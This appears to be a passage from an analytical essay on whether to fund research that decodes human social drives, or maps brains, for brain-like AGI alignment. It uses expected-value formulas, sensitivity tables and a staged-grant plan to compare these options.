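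Neglect can mean that a good idea has had too little attention, or that most experts considered it and decided not to pursue it. With so few people involved, it's hard to tell which.

### A formula for one grant

The value of a grant can be estimated with one multiplication and one subtraction:

net value = reward × decoded × caused × safer × adopted × stakes − harm

Each term assumes that the ones before it have come true:

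- **Reward** is the chance that the first dangerously powerful AI has an explicit reward function and keeps learning from it.
- **Decoded** is the chance that somebody turns a human social drive into usable code before that AI arrives.
- **Caused** is the chance that this happens in time only because of the grant.
- **Safer** is the chance that the code makes such an AI safer.
- **Adopted** is the chance that the developers use it.
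- **Stakes** is how far a working design would then lower the risk of catastrophe.

To estimate the harm, a funder can start from the earlier formula for how far a grant brings brain-like AGI forward, which needs a figure for total spending. Astera's $1 billion and the $500 million that Flourish reportedly raised make $1.5 billion. If brain-like AGI is ten years away, a $10 million grant brings it forward by:

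10 years × spillover × (10 / 1,500)

Spillover is the share of the results that reveals how the brain learns. The estimate below assumes that each year of lost preparation adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, but only if the dangerous AI is brain-like.

Here are three invented sets of inputs for a $10 million project to decode one social drive. The last three rows give the chances in a million of preventing or causing a catastrophe.

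| | Sceptic | Middle | Supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Decoded | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Caused | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Safer | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Adopted | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Stakes | 10 points | 20 points | 40 points |
| Spillover | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Benefit | 0.05 | 36 | 3,500 |
| Harm | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| **Net value** | **−13** | **26** | **3,495** |

In the middle column, the chance of both a suitable AI and a decoded drive is 30 per cent of 20 per cent, or 6 per cent. The grant makes the difference in a twentieth of those cases, which leaves 0.3 per cent. The design works in a fifth of these, and developers adopt a working design 30 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.018 per cent. Adoption lowers the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, so the grant prevents a catastrophe 36 times in a million. The grant also brings brain-like AGI forward by about 29 hours,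 which adds 10 in a million to the risk of catastrophe.

None of the sceptic's inputs is outlandish. Herd's forecast, for example, leaves 10 to 50 per cent for all kinds of AI other than extended LLMs combined. The supporter's estimate of the benefit is still 70,000 times the sceptic's, because six moderate disagreements multiply together. The sceptic also thinks the grant does harm, though very little.

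The supporter's result of 3,495 in a million for $10 million is implausibly high. At that rate, a billion dollars would remove about 35 percentage points of risk, and hardly anything in philanthropy works that well. Giving this result even a little weight also raises the average sharply. A funder who was 99 per cent sure of the middle column and gave the supporter's column the remaining 1 per cent would get about 61 in a million, more than double the middle result. Before justifying this grant by a small chance of an enormous payoff, a funder should check whether the same reasoning would justify every other long shot on the list.

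### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the middle column and changes one input at a time to the sceptic's or the supporter's value.

| Input changed | Net value with the sceptic's input | Net value with the supporter's input |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded | −1 | 80 |
| Safer | −1 | 80 |
| Caused | 4 | 62 |
| Stakes | 8 | 62 |
| Reward | 9 | 61 |
| Adopted | 2 | 50 |
| Spillover | −4 | 34 |

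The order of the table depends on how widely the invented inputs differ, but the table is still useful for deciding what to find out. Whether a human-like drive makes an AI safer and how fast a drive can be decoded matter equally here, and both matter more than the debate about LLMs, which takes up most of the argument over this research. A small team can begin to test the safety question with simulated agents in a few months, but a funder can learn how fast decoding goes only by paying for years of laboratory work.

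Spillover is the only input that could make an otherwise good grant clearly harmful. The funder can partly control it by choosing which drive to study and setting the terms of publication.

### Why the inputs move together

Multiplying the chances gives the wrong answer if someone estimates each one separately, because several of them depend on the same events. Progress in LLMs is the clearest case. If LLMs stall before they become dangerous, brain-like AGI is more likely to come first, and neuroscientists also get more time.

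Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of a stall:

| | LLMs stall (40%) | LLMs keep improving (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable reward function | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Drive decoded in time | 35% | 10% | 20% |
| Both | 21% | 1% | 9% |

The two averages are the same as in the middle column, and multiplying them gives 6 per cent. But the true chance of both is 9 per cent, which raises the benefit of the grant from 36 to 54 in a million.

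Adoption may move the other way, because if brain-like AGI takes off as fast as Byrnes expects, its developers would have less time to look for a safer reward function than a large company slowly extending an LLM. If developers adopted the design 20 per cent of the time after a stall and 37 per cent otherwise, the average would still be about 30 per cent, but the benefit would fall back to 38. The two errors almost cancel here by luck, and other invented numbers would give a different result.

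If LLM progress stalled and disappointed investors, Astera and others would probably spend more on brain research, so someone might decode a drive without the grant. That spending would also speed up the discovery of the brain's learning algorithm.

Several inputs depend on Byrnes's theory. If he is wrong that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the rules for compassion, researchers are less likely to find a usable circuit, and whatever they do find is less likely to make an AI kind. Someone who trusts him will tend to choose high values for both probabilities. The supporter's column is therefore more plausible than it would be if its six favorable values were independent, and evidence against the theory should lower several inputs together.

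A funder can avoid most of these mistakes by writing out three or four scenarios, estimating the whole chain within each, and then averaging the results.

### The break-even point

Whether the middle result of 26 in a million justifies the grant depends on what the same $10 million would achieve elsewhere. Suppose the $1.85 billion in spending expected for 2026 lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Each $10 million then lowers the risk by an average of 54 in a million. The next $10 million should do less, because funders pick the best projects first. If it does half as much, it lowers the risk by 27 in a million, almost the same as the drive-circuit grant.

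In the middle column, benefit and harm both grow in proportion to the chance that the AI has a suitable reward function. That makes it easy to work out how high this chance has to be:

| Effect of all AI safety giving in 2026 | Value of the next $10 million | Chance of a suitable reward function needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 13.5 | 16% |
| 1 point | 27 | 31% |
| 2 points | 54 | 62% |
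| 4 points | 108 | Impossible |

So the more a funder believes in ordinary alignment work, the more confident they need to be that advanced AI will be brain-like to justify this grant. Someone who thinks most of that work is useless, as some of Byrnes's colleagues do, should find it much easier to justify.

Other projects compete for the money. Manifund reports that reviewers for grantmaking.ai, a small programme, endorsed 91 of 581 applications but had enough to fund only 33, at about $30,000 each. Ten million dollars would pay for about 330 such grants. At the larger end, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments to a whole safety research organisation that roughly equal the cost of one year of the five-brain plan.

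However, money for AI safety has been growing faster than the field can plausibly absorb it. The expected total for 2026 is more than three times the 2025 total, and comes to about $1.7 million for each of the 1,100 people who worked in the field in 2025. Much of this will go to computers and new staff, but if good LLM projects become harder to find, the figure that other grants have to beat will fall and neglected subjects will look better.

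### What Byrnes's change of direction implies

Byrnes rates reverse-engineering social instincts five stars out of five, but he has mostly stopped working on it. In *My AGI safety research*, written at the end of 2024, he put the project on hold because he had a backlog of questions about what a safe reward function, training environment and test would look like. He expected to return to neuroscience eventually, but only after thinking hard about what he wanted from it. He spent 2025 on alignment design and planned to do the same in 2026, with occasional neuroscience on the side.

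This is better evidence than his star ratings. Byrnes finds neuroscience much easier and more satisfying than alignment, which he compares to wading through mud. He also has the most to gain if people believe that neuroscience is the bottleneck. His move to alignment work despite this suggests that he really thinks it matters more.

The diminishing returns on Byrnes's theoretical work count against paying for more theory of the same kind. A second theorist who read the same papers would probably meet them too, and a grant can't enlarge Byrnes's own project because he already has a salary from Astera and isn't looking to hire or supervise anyone. A grant would do more good paying someone to challenge the theory, such as a neuroscientist who doubts that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes gives three stars to checking his claims about the brain, and says that if they turn out to be baloney,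 readers should throw out the rest of his series too.

Byrnes's decision is weaker evidence about the value of laboratory work. In the same 2024 review, he notes that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of tiny groups of cells with peculiar roles, and that most remain unmeasured. He thought his own work might hit a dead end for lack of this data. If theory has reached its limit partly for that reason, experiments are worth more than before.

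But he stopped because he thought he knew enough to start on the design, not because he was stuck, and the design proved to be the hard part. If a designer wouldn't know how to use a better account of the hypothalamus, a laboratory that supplied one would be premature at best. A funder can decide case by case by asking which line of the pseudocode an experiment could change. Testing whether compassion and spite use separate cells could change one, since the result bears on whether a developer can keep compassion and drop spite, but a survey of every cell type in a nucleus probably wouldn't.

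### Four ways to spend the money

The costs of theory, laboratory work and design in this table are guesses.

| Activity | Cost | First useful result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory from existing papers | $250,000 a year per person | Months | A plausible story that nobody can check |
| Decoding one drive in a laboratory | $5 million to $10 million | Three to five years | A correct answer about mice that developers can't use |
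| Mapping whole brains | $150 million for five | Two to three years if everything goes to plan, probably much longer | Late delivery, and help for people who want the learning algorithm |
| Designing and testing reward functions | $1 million a year for a small team | Weeks to months | Success in toy agents that doesn't carry over to powerful ones |

Theory research couldn't use $10 million. We can roughly compare the others by changing some of the formula's middle inputs. Reward function design doesn't depend on decoding a circuit first, so suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of being ready in time. It could also be used in an LLM that keeps learning from reward, which raises the first input to 40 per cent. But a design with no counterpart in nature has a lower chance of working, say 10 per cent, and better rewards can make agents more capable, so its spillover is 10 per cent. Mapping is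 half as likely as the laboratory to lead to a decoded drive in time. Its spillover is 50 per cent for a whole brain and 5 per cent for the Steering Subsystem alone.

| Use of $10 million | Benefit | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function design | 72 | 27 | 45 |
| Decoding one drive | 36 | 10 | 26 |
| Part of a Steering Subsystem map | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Part of a whole-brain map | 18 | 100 | −82 |

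The last row depends almost entirely on the spillover. Byrnes, who thinks a map reveals much more about drives than about learning, would choose a lower figure for it. The benefit and the harm cancel at 9 per cent, and below that the map does more good than harm. Even with no spillover, it would fall short of the 27 that ordinary alignment work achieves in the middle case.

Regardless of these numbers, design comes first because it is quick and cheap, and a funder could use its results to decide whether the slower work is worth paying for. If a sympathy reward works no better than a plain penalty, there is little point in spending five years studying the neurons behind it.

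### Benefits outside alignment

Supporters of mapping can point to benefits that would remain even if the alignment plan failed. IFP's proposal describes autism, schizophrenia, major depression and binge eating as disorders in which the brain's large-scale anatomy is intact but its long-range wiring differs. A complete map would give psychiatrists a diagram of healthy wiring for comparison. The proposal also mentions energy-efficient, brain-inspired computer chips and obesity drugs, since GLP-1 drugs act partly on the hypothalamus. Cheaper microscopes, barcodes and tracing software would help nearly every neuroscientist.

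Marblestone and Payne are pitching a project, and some of the benefits they describe are more likely than others. The tools are the most likely benefit, since researchers could use them even if the team never finished mapping a brain. The psychiatric benefit is further off. Maps of one healthy mouse of each sex can't show what goes wrong in depression, so researchers would also have to map affected animals and then find out whether the difference exists in people. Drug companies developed GLP-1 drugs, which treat obesity, without a wiring map, so the lack of one evidently didn't hold them back, but a map might help them find a successor with fewer side effects.

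Decoding individual drives has a more direct medical use. Loneliness often accompanies depression, and a team that understands how a mouse's brain registers loneliness has found specific cells for a drug to act on.

An alignment budget shouldn't pay for medical benefits. Its donors gave money to make AI safer, and could have given to a medical charity if they had wanted better treatments. A funder that counts cures in favour of mapping also has to compare mapping with the best medical research, where the five-brain plan would face much stronger competition than it does in alignment.

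The medical benefits might still attract other funders. In the middle case, $10 million spent on a Steering Subsystem map is worth 8 to alignment, while the same money could achieve 27 elsewhere. An alignment funder should therefore pay no more than about $3 million of every $10 million, and only if medical or public funders wouldn't cover the whole cost. In return, it could ask for things those funders have no reason to want, such as starting with the hypothalamus or holding back the map of the cortex.

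If other funders share the cost, they will want the work to serve their goals too. That should harm a map less than a theory, because what a map shows doesn't depend on who funds it. A foundation with several causes could more simply split the cost between its own programmes. Coefficient Giving, which works in about a dozen areas, could charge the medical share to a different programme and judge each part by its own standard.

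### A staged grant

Since so much depends on inputs that early work could clarify, a funder should avoid committing the whole $10 million at once. AI safety funders already work this way. According to Manifund, Coefficient's Project Tailwind offers new organisations $200,000 to $2 million to begin with, then up to $20 million, and more than that only to those ready to grow. A grant for drive circuits could have three stages:

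| Stage | Length and budget | Continue if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Code and written predictions | 9 months, $0.5 million | Agents with social rewards treat others better than agents with a plain penalty, in ways the theorist predicted | The plain penalty works as well, or the theory fits any result |
| 2. Larger agents and a formula for mice | 18 months, $2 million | The effect survives in an LLM-based agent, and a formula predicts what a mouse will give up for company | No AI developer is willing to try the code, or the formula fails on new mice |
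| 3. One social drive | 3 years, $7.5 million | Each yearly review finds a result that would change the code | Another funder takes over, or most of the findings concern learning |

In the first stage, the theorist should give the predictions to an outside reviewer before anyone runs the agents. A researcher who doubts the theory should also design some of the tests.

The mouse experiment in the second stage can use the loneliness circuit. The team could let a mouse choose between company and food, fit the formula to some of the choices and test it on the rest. This would show whether neuroscientists can derive a reward function from a circuit, though it wouldn't decode anything new.

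Staging saves money if the checkpoints are any good. Suppose that the project has a 30 per cent chance of passing the first and then a 50 per cent chance of passing the second. The expected cost in millions is:

0.5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.15 × 7.5 = 2.2

The other $7.8 million goes back to ordinary alignment work. If the checkpoints wrongly stop a third of the projects that would have succeeded, the benefit falls from 36 to 24, but the cost falls by a much larger proportion, so the net value per $10 million spent rises from 26 to about 98. If the checkpoints are no better than chance, the net value drops to about 14, because the funder has paid for two rounds of uninformative tests. The quality of the tests therefore matters more than the size of the grant.

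Funding the work in stages delays it. If the work began in January 2027, the third stage would start in the spring of 2029 and end in the spring of 2032, about half a year before Metaculus's median date for a general AI system. A funder who expects AGI that early could pay a laboratory during the second stage to breed the mice it will need for the third, which would cost little and save months.

Events outside the project could be reasons to stop parts of it. If LLMs begin to finish month-long research projects without help, the funder should withhold the money for the third stage and spend it on reward functions for LLMs instead. If a company releases a system that keeps learning from reward while customers use it, the funder should speed up the design work and probably end the laboratory work, which would no longer finish in time.

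Mapping needs a separate checkpoint because this budget couldn't cover it. An alignment funder could promise a contribution that depends on the 10-cubic-millimetre pilot and on how long the pilot shows a person needs to proofread each neuron. At 10 minutes per neuron, proofreading a mouse's 70 million neurons would take about 5,800 person-years, or $580 million at $100,000 a year. At one minute, it would cost about $58 million. If the pilot doesn't get close to one minute, the funder should not contribute, even if the images are excellent.
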